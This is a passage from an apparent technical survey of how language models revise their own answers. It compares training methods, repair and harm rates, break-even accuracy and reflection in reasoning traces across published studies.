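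The table supports the training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate which part helped. Removing Forced Rethinking removes the trigger, the imitation loss and that loss's supply of correct examples. It probably changes the prompt too. The rethinking-stage prompt tells the model to question and verify its reasoning regularly, with phrases such as "Wait a moment", whereas the first-stage prompt is an ordinary request to reason step by step. To credit the trigger, we'd want to test a version that imitated the same number of correct responses without the trigger, and another that changed only the prompt.

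### What later methods reward

Later work keeps the basic recipe but disagrees about which parts of a reply should earn a reward.

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to imitation with more carefully built examples. The model attempts a problem, checks the attempt, and tries again if the check finds it incorrect. The wrong attempts in the examples come from the model's own replies, and harder problems have more of them. The model reads these attempts during training, but the loss leaves them out, so it doesn't learn to write them. The checks are supposed to test an answer without solving the problem again, since a model that solves it again in the same way may well repeat its error. For example, if 27 increased by twice a number is 39 and the proposed number is 6, the check substitutes 6 and confirms that 27 + 12 = 39.

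After imitation, the model is trained with reinforcement learning in one of two forms. The outcome version gives +1 or −1 for the last solution only. The process version scores every step, giving each attempt +1 if it is right and each check +1 if its verdict is true. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the process version raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts from 62% to 75%, compared with 66% for the outcome version. But recognizing a wrong answer helps only if the model can then find a better one, and the outcome version scored slightly higher on the problems themselves.

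Han and colleagues reward different parts of their tagged reply at different stages of training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model learns the format by imitation, including the rule to stop once the critique approves the draft. The first stage of reinforcement learning rewards a correct draft and a correct T or F verdict on it, and leaves the revised solution out of the updates. The second stage rewards a correct final answer and adds a term for the revision. In their published settings, this term penalizes every revision, although they describe it as a reward for successful corrections. The penalty is 0.1 for fixing a wrong draft, 0.3 for failing to fix one, and 0.5 for revising a draft that was already correct.

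With the 1 point for a right final answer included, a wrong draft earns 0 if left alone, 0.9 if repaired, and −0.3 if the revision fails. If p is the chance that a revision succeeds, revising a wrong draft raises the expected score when 0.9p − 0.3(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above 25%. A right draft left alone earns 1, so the scoring doesn't reward writing a wrong draft on purpose to repair it. It favors stopping when the draft is probably right or a revision is unlikely to improve it.

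*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the prompting method of almost the same name, uses the simplest reward. The model first trains on solving a batch of problems. The program then picks one of the model's solutions to each problem at random, right or wrong, and prompts the model to review and improve it. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the solution is right. In both phases, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for improving on the first solution.

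On the training problems, this model's harm rate fell almost to zero, while its repair rate stayed above that of a model trained with GRPO. It therefore did not simply learn to repeat its drafts, as SCoRe's history might have led us to expect. The separation of the training phases may explain this. In the second phase, the model writes several revisions of the same fixed draft, and these are compared only with each other. If the draft is wrong, copying it earns no reward, and a revision that fixes it scores higher than those that don't. If the draft is right and every revision keeps it right, all the advantages are zero, so training does not encourage copying. The reward for a revision is also never applied to the draft, so the model has no incentive to write a wrong draft and then correct it.

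Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Cog-Rethinker*, use revision for a different purpose. A weak model learns nothing from a question when all its replies are wrong, so the program prompts it to try again in two stages. The first prompt tells the model to break the problem into smaller ones and includes a worked example of a similar problem. If every reply is still wrong, a second prompt shows the model a failed solution and tells it to write a corrected one. When either prompt produces a right answer, the program pairs that answer with the ordinary prompt and trains the model to imitate it.

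The finished model has no separate rethink step and is tested without the special prompts. Revision was used to find good training examples. This is attractive if the extra calls would be too slow or expensive for users, but the test scores don't measure how well the model revises.

### Training a model to start again

All of these methods show the model a draft and train it to produce something better. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from VL-Rethinker, trains a model to abandon its reasoning and restart from the question alone.

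To support restarting, they cut wrong replies off at different points, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with starting afresh. For most of the wrong replies, continuing from just the first 20% already lowered accuracy significantly. They also sampled 128 replies to each problem and found that longer replies were correct less often. It is hard for a model to recover from a bad start by writing more, which is a problem for any rethink step that keeps the earlier reasoning in context.

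In training, the program cuts replies at random points and samples eight continuations from each. A continuation can end in a right answer, which earns 1, a wrong answer, which earns 0, or a decision to restart. A restart earns the estimated chance of eventually getting the problem right from the beginning:

restart reward = C × (1 − S^R) / (1 − S)

C is the share of right answers among continuations of the *other* cut-off replies to the same question, S is the share of those continuations that restart, and R is the maximum number of rounds, set to five. Suppose 40% of those continuations are right, 40% are wrong and 20% restart. The reward is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.2⁵) / 0.8, or almost 0.5. So the model does better to continue if its current reasoning has more than a 50% chance of being right, and to restart if it has less.

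This reward gives a model fair credit for abandoning a line of reasoning. Under ordinary scoring, a model with a hopeless line of reasoning loses nothing by guessing, and training reinforces the guess if it happens to be right. With Re², restarts rose from 0.5% of replies to over 30%. The model restarted most on the hardest problems, and it almost always declined to answer those that the original model never solved. Accuracy improved most on problems that a DAPO-trained model solved only some of the time. On one such group, it was 51.2% with DAPO and 81.7% with Re².

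### How much did each method gain?

The table gives average scores across each paper's own benchmarks. The benchmarks differ, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Method and model | Baseline | Baseline's score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2R, from Ma and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of a stronger model's long reasoning | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| Cog-Rethinker, from Sun and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO | 51.8 | 53.3 |
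| Structured Reasoning, from Han and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| ThinkTwice, from Jiao and colleagues, on Qwen3-4B | GRPO, with the same request to revise | 67.4 | 71.9 |
| Re², from Wang and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO | 43.0 | 47.4 |

Every method beat its baseline by 1.4 to 4.5 points, but training a model to revise may raise its average score for reasons other than revision.

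S2R raised accuracy on MATH500 from 51.0% to 84.4%, with the imitation stage alone reaching 81.6%. The starting score came from a Qwen model that hadn't been instruction-tuned, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2% without S2R. After imitation, S2R's repair rate was only 6.5% and its harm rate 2.0%. If those rates hold for MATH500, about 82% of first answers must have been right before revision, and revision barely changed the total. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the repair rate to 13.6% and cut the harm rate to 1.0%, so by the same arithmetic revision added about 1.5 points. On another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning cut the harm rate from 8.4% to 3.9%, while the repair rate barely changed. As with SCoRe, much of the benefit came from learning to leave right answers alone.

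Cog-Rethinker's results bear on the question VL-Rethinker left open, because Sun and colleagues did test their method without its imitation loss. Without that loss, the 7-billion-parameter model scored below DAPO on eight of the nine benchmarks, so the special prompts helped only when the model also imitated the answers they produced. When the reflection prompt was removed instead, the model solved one fewer problem on MATH500 and five fewer of the 30 on AIME 2025. The tasks and models differ from those in VL-Rethinker, but these results show that an imitation loss can matter as much as the prompt that supplies its examples.

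Imitation doesn't reliably help, though. In Structured Reasoning, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 43.6 to 39.2, and the model needed both stages of reinforcement learning to score above GRPO. Han and colleagues may have a stronger case for efficiency. On MATH500, their 3-billion-parameter model's replies were up to about half as long as those of commonly used alternatives, because it stopped after approving its own draft.

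ThinkTwice shows the largest gain in the table, but its scores are pass@4, a generous measure that estimates the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is right. A user with four different answers and no answer key can't easily tell which one is right. The gain from revision is also less impressive than the final score. On AIME, revision raised ThinkTwice's pass@4 from 44.1% to 60.4%, a gain of 16.3 points. Before any of this training, revision raised the same model's score from 29.2% to 45.3%, a gain of 16.1 points. GRPO training reduced that gain to about 10 points, so ThinkTwice seems to have preserved an existing ability to benefit from revision while improving the drafts. That is still useful, and over 300 steps the training took only 3% longer than GRPO.

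Wang and colleagues gave Re² and DAPO the same number of generated tokens in training. In the main test, however, they let Re² restart until it produced an answer, while the DAPO model had one try, so Re² could use more computation per question. They also ran a fairer test that counted each restart as one of the allowed samples and took a majority vote over the answers. With more than 64 samples, Re² was ahead and still improving after DAPO had levelled off. With only a few samples, it could do worse than DAPO, because on hard problems it used many of them on restarts and had few answers left to vote on.

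## When does revision repair more answers than it spoils?

Revision affects accuracy only when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Zhang counted both kinds of change, along with the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
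| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

The model repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers, a repair rate of 35.0%. It spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. The number of right answers rose by 337, which raised accuracy by 25.5 percentage points.

### How initial accuracy changes the result

The repair rate applies only to answers that start out wrong, and the harm rate only to those that start out right. To get the effect on overall accuracy, we have to multiply each rate by the share of questions it applies to:

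change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × repair rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Llama's initial accuracy was 17.4%, so revision gained 0.826 × 35.0%, or 28.9 points, and lost 0.174 × 19.1%, or 3.3 points. The difference matches the count, apart from rounding.

Revision breaks even when the gain equals the loss. Solving for initial accuracy gives

break-even accuracy = repair rate / (repair rate + harm rate)

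With Llama's rates, the break-even initial accuracy is 0.350 / 0.541, or about 65%. A model with the same rates and an initial accuracy of 90% would lose almost 14 points by revising. In practice the rates would differ, because a more accurate model's remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, and it may be less likely to change its right answers. The formula still shows how good revision has to be. At 95% initial accuracy, the repair rate must be 19 times the harm rate to break even.

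The next table applies the formula to more of Zhang's counts. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In Corr2Cause, the model must judge whether statements about correlations support a causal claim.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
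| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |

Llama-3.1-70B repaired the same share of its wrong answers as the 8-billion-parameter model and spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones. It still lost accuracy, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

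### Did the first attempt have room to reason?

An initial accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school maths. When Huang and colleagues gave the older Llama-2-70b-chat 200 GSM8K problems, it scored 62.0% on its first attempt. Zhang reports 35.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, a newer model of the same size. Huang and colleagues' first prompt asks for an explanation before the answer, while some of Zhang's protocols ask directly for the answer.

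Zhang doesn't publish the first prompt for the Llama-3.1-8B run, but the other GSM8K scores also suggest that many models had few tokens to work out an answer. Most of the ordinary instruction-tuned models scored between 10% and 47% on their first attempt. Most of the models trained to reason at length scored between 55% and 95%, though GPT-OSS-20B scored only 46%. In the one run of an ordinary model that Zhang documents in detail, OLMo-3-7B was limited to 256 tokens and received the question without its usual chat markers.

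If Llama-3.1-8B had to give its first answer without written working, part of its 25.5-point gain came from a poor first attempt. The second attempt may not have allowed working either, since Zhang's review prompt for arithmetic allows only a verdict and an answer. Either way, the revised score of 43.0% is low enough that asking for an explanation the first time might have worked better.

### Early failures and the answer key

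In 2023, after several papers had reported large gains from self-correction, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce them with four then-current models. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models on samples of 200 questions.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
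| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first, 183 after one round of revision and 178 after two. It started with only nine wrong answers, so even if it had fixed them all, spoiling 5% of its right answers would have cancelled the gain. Llama-2 started with many more wrong answers and still did worse after revision, so high initial accuracy doesn't explain all the losses.

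Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was right. The researchers thought revision was especially risky on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, because its wrong options often look relevant. A request to reconsider can lead the model to switch to a different one.

The wording of the review prompt affected the results, but none of the wordings tested improved accuracy. When asked to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost only one of its 183 correct answers on GSM8K. With the same prompt, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one review and to 41.5% after two.

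The earlier papers got their gains by using the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which makes the harm rate zero. The formula then reduces to (1 − initial accuracy) × repair rate, which can't be negative however badly the model reviews its work. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answer key, but fell to 41.8% without it.

To get that result, GPT-3.5 had to repair 57% of its wrong answers. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that crossed out a wrong answer and guessed among the rest would be right a quarter of the time. If it crossed out that guess when it was wrong and tried again, it would repair half of its wrong answers in two rounds. Most of the gain therefore required no insight into the mistake.

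Huang and colleagues also objected that some gains disappear when the comparison allows equal computing or a clearer first prompt.

### Results from newer models

Zhang's much broader 2026 study covers 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters, in 82 combinations of model and test. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of the 82 combinations (20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause), so revision did not reliably help or harm.

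On BoolQ, accuracy changed by less than one point in 18 of the 28 cases, and no model gained more than 1.7 points. Some losses were far larger. Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.5 points and Phi-4-reasoning lost 9.5, while Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model for coding, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Since guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, Devstral-2's low score is probably due more to unreadable or misread replies than to reconsideration. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points, and the next largest gain was 6.5.

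The largest gain on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, should also be interpreted with caution. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all had the same initial accuracy of 84.77%, as we'd expect if they answered "no" to nearly every question and "no" was correct about 85% of the time. The review prompt tells the model to correct its answer if the premise doesn't justify it. This could make a model more inclined to answer "no", which could raise its score by many points even if it found no errors in its reasoning.

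Zhang also tested the five review wordings, from "keep" to "switch", on 11 models. Each wording started from the same first answers to BoolQ, so differences in the drafts couldn't affect the comparison. Stronger encouragement to switch led to more repairs but a larger increase in spoiled answers. Qwen2.5-7B often assigned the right answer a lower probability after the review than before. These results fit the trade-off in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, which uses the same four outcomes to measure separately how well a model keeps right answers and how well it fixes wrong ones.

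Zhang checked the individual replies from two of the GSM8K runs. OLMo-3-7B's score stayed at 533 because of the rule that kept its original answers. The score of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, fell from 1,220 to 1,216, with 27 answers repaired and 31 spoiled. But 650 of its first reasoning traces and 546 of its second ones hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before the model had finished, and the program then made it answer within eight tokens.

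Almost half of the drafts therefore came from interrupted reasoning. Some of the 27 repairs may have happened because the second attempt got further, and some of the 31 losses may have happened because it was cut off at a worse point, so Zhang warns against treating these as changes between two completed lines of reasoning. The other 80 results were not checked in this way.

### Can a program choose which answers to revise?

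If the same model repairs some answers and spoils others, the obvious response is to revise only the answers that revision would help. Zhang tries to identify these answers with gates based on features of the first reply. A gate produces more correct answers than never revising if it allows more repairs than harmful changes, and more than always revising if it blocks more harmful changes than repairs.

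With a gate, Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.6% on GSM8K, up from 17.4% without revision but only 0.6 points better than revising every answer. The gate let through 369 of the 381 repairs and 24 of the 44 harmful changes. It therefore blocked 12 repairs and 20 harmful changes, a net gain of eight correct answers over revising everything. The gate helped Qwen2.5-7B much more on BoolQ, where revising every answer lowered accuracy. There it accepted 276 repairs and only 106 harmful changes.

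Gates beat both keeping and revising every answer in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Their median gain over the first answers was half a point or less on each test. When Zhang chose one policy for each model and test (always keep, always revise, or use the gate), it still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. These figures may be too favourable, because Zhang couldn't confirm that every gate was tuned and tested on separate questions.

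The gate can save computation even when it adds little accuracy. On BoolQ, the median saving was 56.5% of the tokens that revising every answer would have used. The median was 2% on Corr2Cause, where the chosen policy saved 3% or less in 14 of the 26 cases and at least 74% in 10 others.

All these comparisons give repaired and spoiled answers equal weight. Zhang gives a formula for weighting harm more heavily, but the experiments don't use it. On BoolQ, Olmo-3.1-32B repaired 96 answers and spoiled 40, so revising every answer raised accuracy. But revising them all isn't worthwhile if spoiling an answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as repairing one is good.

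*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests why good gates are hard to build. Confidence helped predict whether a model would revise its answer but not whether the revision would succeed, both on trivia questions and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A gate that selects uncertain answers could therefore select many that the model can't fix.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) studied models that changed their answers after reading assertions about the question. The models' initial confidence only weakly predicted which right answers they would abandon, with a median score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the assertion had no named source, the models justified 95% of their harmful changes with an after-the-fact argument about the content. A persuasive reason for changing an answer is therefore poor evidence that the change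 is right.

### Where answers are easy to check

The most encouraging recent results come from problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds. Finding an assignment can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

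The paper gives the four outcomes as shares of all questions. The table converts them to repair and harm rates and compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test of expert knowledge.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT repair / harm | HLE accuracy | HLE repair / harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
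| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% / 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% / 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, the models repaired at least half of their wrong answers and spoiled hardly any right ones. Gemini 3 Pro started at 97% accuracy and still improved, fixing all seven of its mistakes. SAT is the clearest example of revision working as intended, but a short program could also check the answers perfectly, so a developer with a real SAT problem would have little reason to rely on the model's own check.

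Accuracy also rose on HLE, but this is not evidence that the weaker models could recognise their errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled 17 of its 22 right answers, and its accuracy rose only because it had 178 wrong answers and fixed 22 of them. A model that gets 11% of multiple-choice questions right can improve by choosing again at random, since a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

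The paper also examined 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Two AI judges rated how easy each task was to check. Revision tended to improve accuracy more on tasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly). It raised average accuracy by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered it by 4.3 points on movie recommendations. But logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, although the judges rated them fairly hard to check, and the task they rated easiest gained only 3.1.

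Some of these gains may have come from extra room to reason. For the open-ended questions in this collection, the first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. DeepSeek V3.1's rise from 35.3% to 47.0% therefore combines the effects of checking the answer and working through the problem. The researchers say they checked their revision prompts for unfair new information, but permission to reason is also an advantage.

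The same paper also tested word games, where a second look can help a player compare moves even when no single move is right. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on almost 99% of turns and its score fell. Such a high rate could be a warning sign, as the paper suggests, but it isn't a reliable one, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and did better.

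### Finding an error and fixing it

To revise an answer successfully, a model must notice that something is wrong, find the mistake, and produce a better answer. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and labelled the first logical mistake in each. Human annotators labelled the solutions for four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

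Models did much worse. The best of the five, GPT-4, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. Prompting models to check every step separately helped them find mistakes but also made them report mistakes in solutions that had none. Each additional check adds a chance of a false alarm, so a more thorough rethink step can raise the harm rate along with the repair rate.

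To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake when given its location, the researchers used a program that deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. Across the five tasks, this repaired between 18% and 44% of wrong answers. Restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%. So some repairs come from trying again, but knowing the mistake's location led to roughly twice as many repairs or more on most tasks.

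Revision spoiled some correct answers even when the model was given the true location of a mistake, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. In one example, the model sorts four words alphabetically, leaves out "hypochlorite" at step four, and puts it back in the final list. Rewriting step four could spoil that answer. In a task about tracking objects as people swap them, revision spoiled 6.7% of the correct answers and repaired 43.9% of the wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, at these rates, revision would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

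The mistake's true location is outside information, so these repairs don't count as intrinsic self-correction. The researchers estimated that the method would work on most tasks if a program could locate mistakes with about 60% to 70% accuracy. A small model they trained to locate mistakes beat prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was only 37.7%.

Later tests support treating recognising errors and repairing them as separate skills, but they complicate the conclusion. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave three older models their own wrong solutions to harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong and repaired 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but repaired 29%, which suggests that it often reached the right answer by solving the problem again rather than identifying its mistake.

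GPT-3.5's 82% doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. The test also provides no harm rate. Li writes in the abstract that all three models did worse when given their own hints about the error's location. The results show this for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek repaired eight of its 30 errors with the hint and five without it. Thirty errors are too few to say much about whether the hints help or hurt DeepSeek.

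A critique may help more if it names the type of error than if it only says which step is wrong. *MMErroR* (2026) showed faulty reasoning to models that take images as well as text. The faulty reasoning alone hardly helped them answer correctly, marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most.

Models also seem to overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared as the model's own. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. This difference in attribution may have helped the Wordle and Hangman revision prompts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which present the move as another player's suggestion.

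Tests with planted errors may exaggerate how much it helps to present an answer as someone else's, since some of Tsui's planted errors were as simple as an answer that was off by one. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have had the knowledge to catch the rest.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested the whole process on eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning in numbered steps. An answer key identified the wrong answers, and the models then had to find their own first mistake and continue from the step before it. With numbered steps, 36% to 90% of these restarts began from error-free reasoning, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% for ordinary unbroken reasoning.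 Restarts from error-free reasoning were 2.7 times as likely as the others to lead to a right answer. The researchers used a consensus of three Claude models to locate the mistakes, so the accuracy of these percentages depends on the accuracy of that consensus.

Without the answer key, the models had to choose which answers to revise. Their checks flagged 76% of the wrong answers they examined, but the process repaired only 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong. The checks also flagged a quarter of the right answers they examined, yet only 3.9% of the initially right answers ended up wrong, partly because a model that restarts a sound solution can reach the same answer again.

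These averages cover very different models and tests, but they give a break-even accuracy of about 73%. More rounds won't necessarily raise it. In later rounds, the models got better at flagging wrong answers but much worse at recognising right ones, so they became less likely to keep a right answer that was still being revised.

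## Do reasoning models change their first answer?

Reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have written it in full. They often then write "wait" or "let me check", sometimes several times, before settling on the same answer. Visible checking is therefore weak evidence that a model is revising effectively. Before adding a rethink step to a reasoning model, it is useful to know how much its existing checks achieve, because the step may only produce more of them.

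### Finding the first answer in a trace

Most traces don't label the draft answer. To find it, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, each problem and the numbered lines of its trace. The model listed every line that contained a candidate answer or was only a trivial step away from one. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of a number and a line gives the number as 7,000,456, the candidate is 456. Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them.

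A program then marks each candidate right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between two candidates a reflection. Suppose the right answer is 15 and a trace gives 12, 15, 15 and 15. The first reflection is corrective because it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The other two are confirmatory because they repeat the previous answer. Repeating the same wrong answer also counts as confirmatory. A reflection can also change a right answer to a wrong one or replace one wrong answer with another.

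The researchers applied this method to eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of maths problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American competition), Olympiad Bench and MATH500. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%.

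### Why 2% is not the repair rate

The 2% is a share of all reflections, including those that start from a right answer and have nothing to correct. Repetition lowers the share further, because gpt-oss-120b is instructed to record an answer every time the trace restates it. A "reflection" may therefore be only a line or two between a result and its repetition. If a model fixes its answer once and then restates it five times, that counts as one correction and five confirmations.

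Comparing the first answer with the final one gives a better idea of what the checks achieved. The table makes this comparison for Qwen3-8B. Its last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. The model must have corrected at least this fraction of its wrong first answers, since any right answers it changed to wrong ones would have reduced the gain.

| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens before / after first answer | Minimum repair rate |
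|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 10,723 / 3,676 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 12,254 / 3,705 | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 6,597 / 3,472 | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7,492 / 3,326 | 28% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,522 / 2,345 | 67% |

On average, Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points after its first answer, the most of the eight models, and the smallest gain was about 1.5 points. So the checks help, and on MATH500 they seem to have fixed at least two-thirds of the wrong answers.

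That last figure probably overstates self-correction. Only 7.8% of the first answers on MATH500 were wrong, while people rejected about 6% of the candidates they inspected across all the tests. If gpt-oss-120b mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the reasoning model will appear to correct itself when it reaches the real one. A change of format can also look like a correction. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer turned only five failed answers into passing ones, all by changing the format.

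### Do corrections matter more on hard questions?

Kang and colleagues' results give only partial support to the argument that corrections are rare because most questions are easy, and that checks matter on the hard ones. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy rose after the first answer by about 6 points on Olympiad Bench and 4 on MATH500, the easiest of these sets, but by only 2 on AIME 2025 and less than 1 on AIME 2024, which are among the hardest. Most models also restated or revised their answers more often on easy problems. Mistral's Magistral Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

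Cutting off the checks still reduced accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5.8 points, twice the difference between the first and final answers in the table. The detector may have stopped some traces before they contained a real answer. Adding a second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether to allow more checking, reduced the average accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

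Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake matters. Someone generating millions of practice problems might accept the trade, but someone who needs one correct answer probably wouldn't.

### What models learn from traces with more checking

Training on long traces improves models, and Kang and colleagues tested whether this is because the models learn to correct themselves. They took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then let the original model finish each shortened trace. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each, with different amounts of checking. Because traces with less checking are shorter, the set with the least checking covered 6,754 questions and the set with the most covered 3,405.

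Kang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of reasoning traces that differed in how much checking they contained. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, the set with the most checking led to final accuracy 4.05 points higher than the set with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and corrections for 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking shows the model several ways to solve a problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

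These traces mostly showed a model confirming a right answer, so one might not expect them to teach correction. A second experiment used about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a trace that included a correction and one in which every candidate was right. The researchers varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%, which made almost no difference. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. SCoRe's developers had also found that imitating corrections is a poor way to learn to make them.

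Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two pairs of models that Kang and colleagues compared. It raised the first-answer accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points, but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points and the gain from reflection by 0.3. A model that has learned from long traces may therefore score higher and write "wait" more often without revising any better.

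### Why models keep checking a right answer

One cause may be that the reasoning conflicts with a guess the model never wrote down. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured such guesses in *The First Impression Problem* by closing a model's reasoning section before it began, which forces a direct answer. They collected 64 direct answers to each question and compared them with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally.

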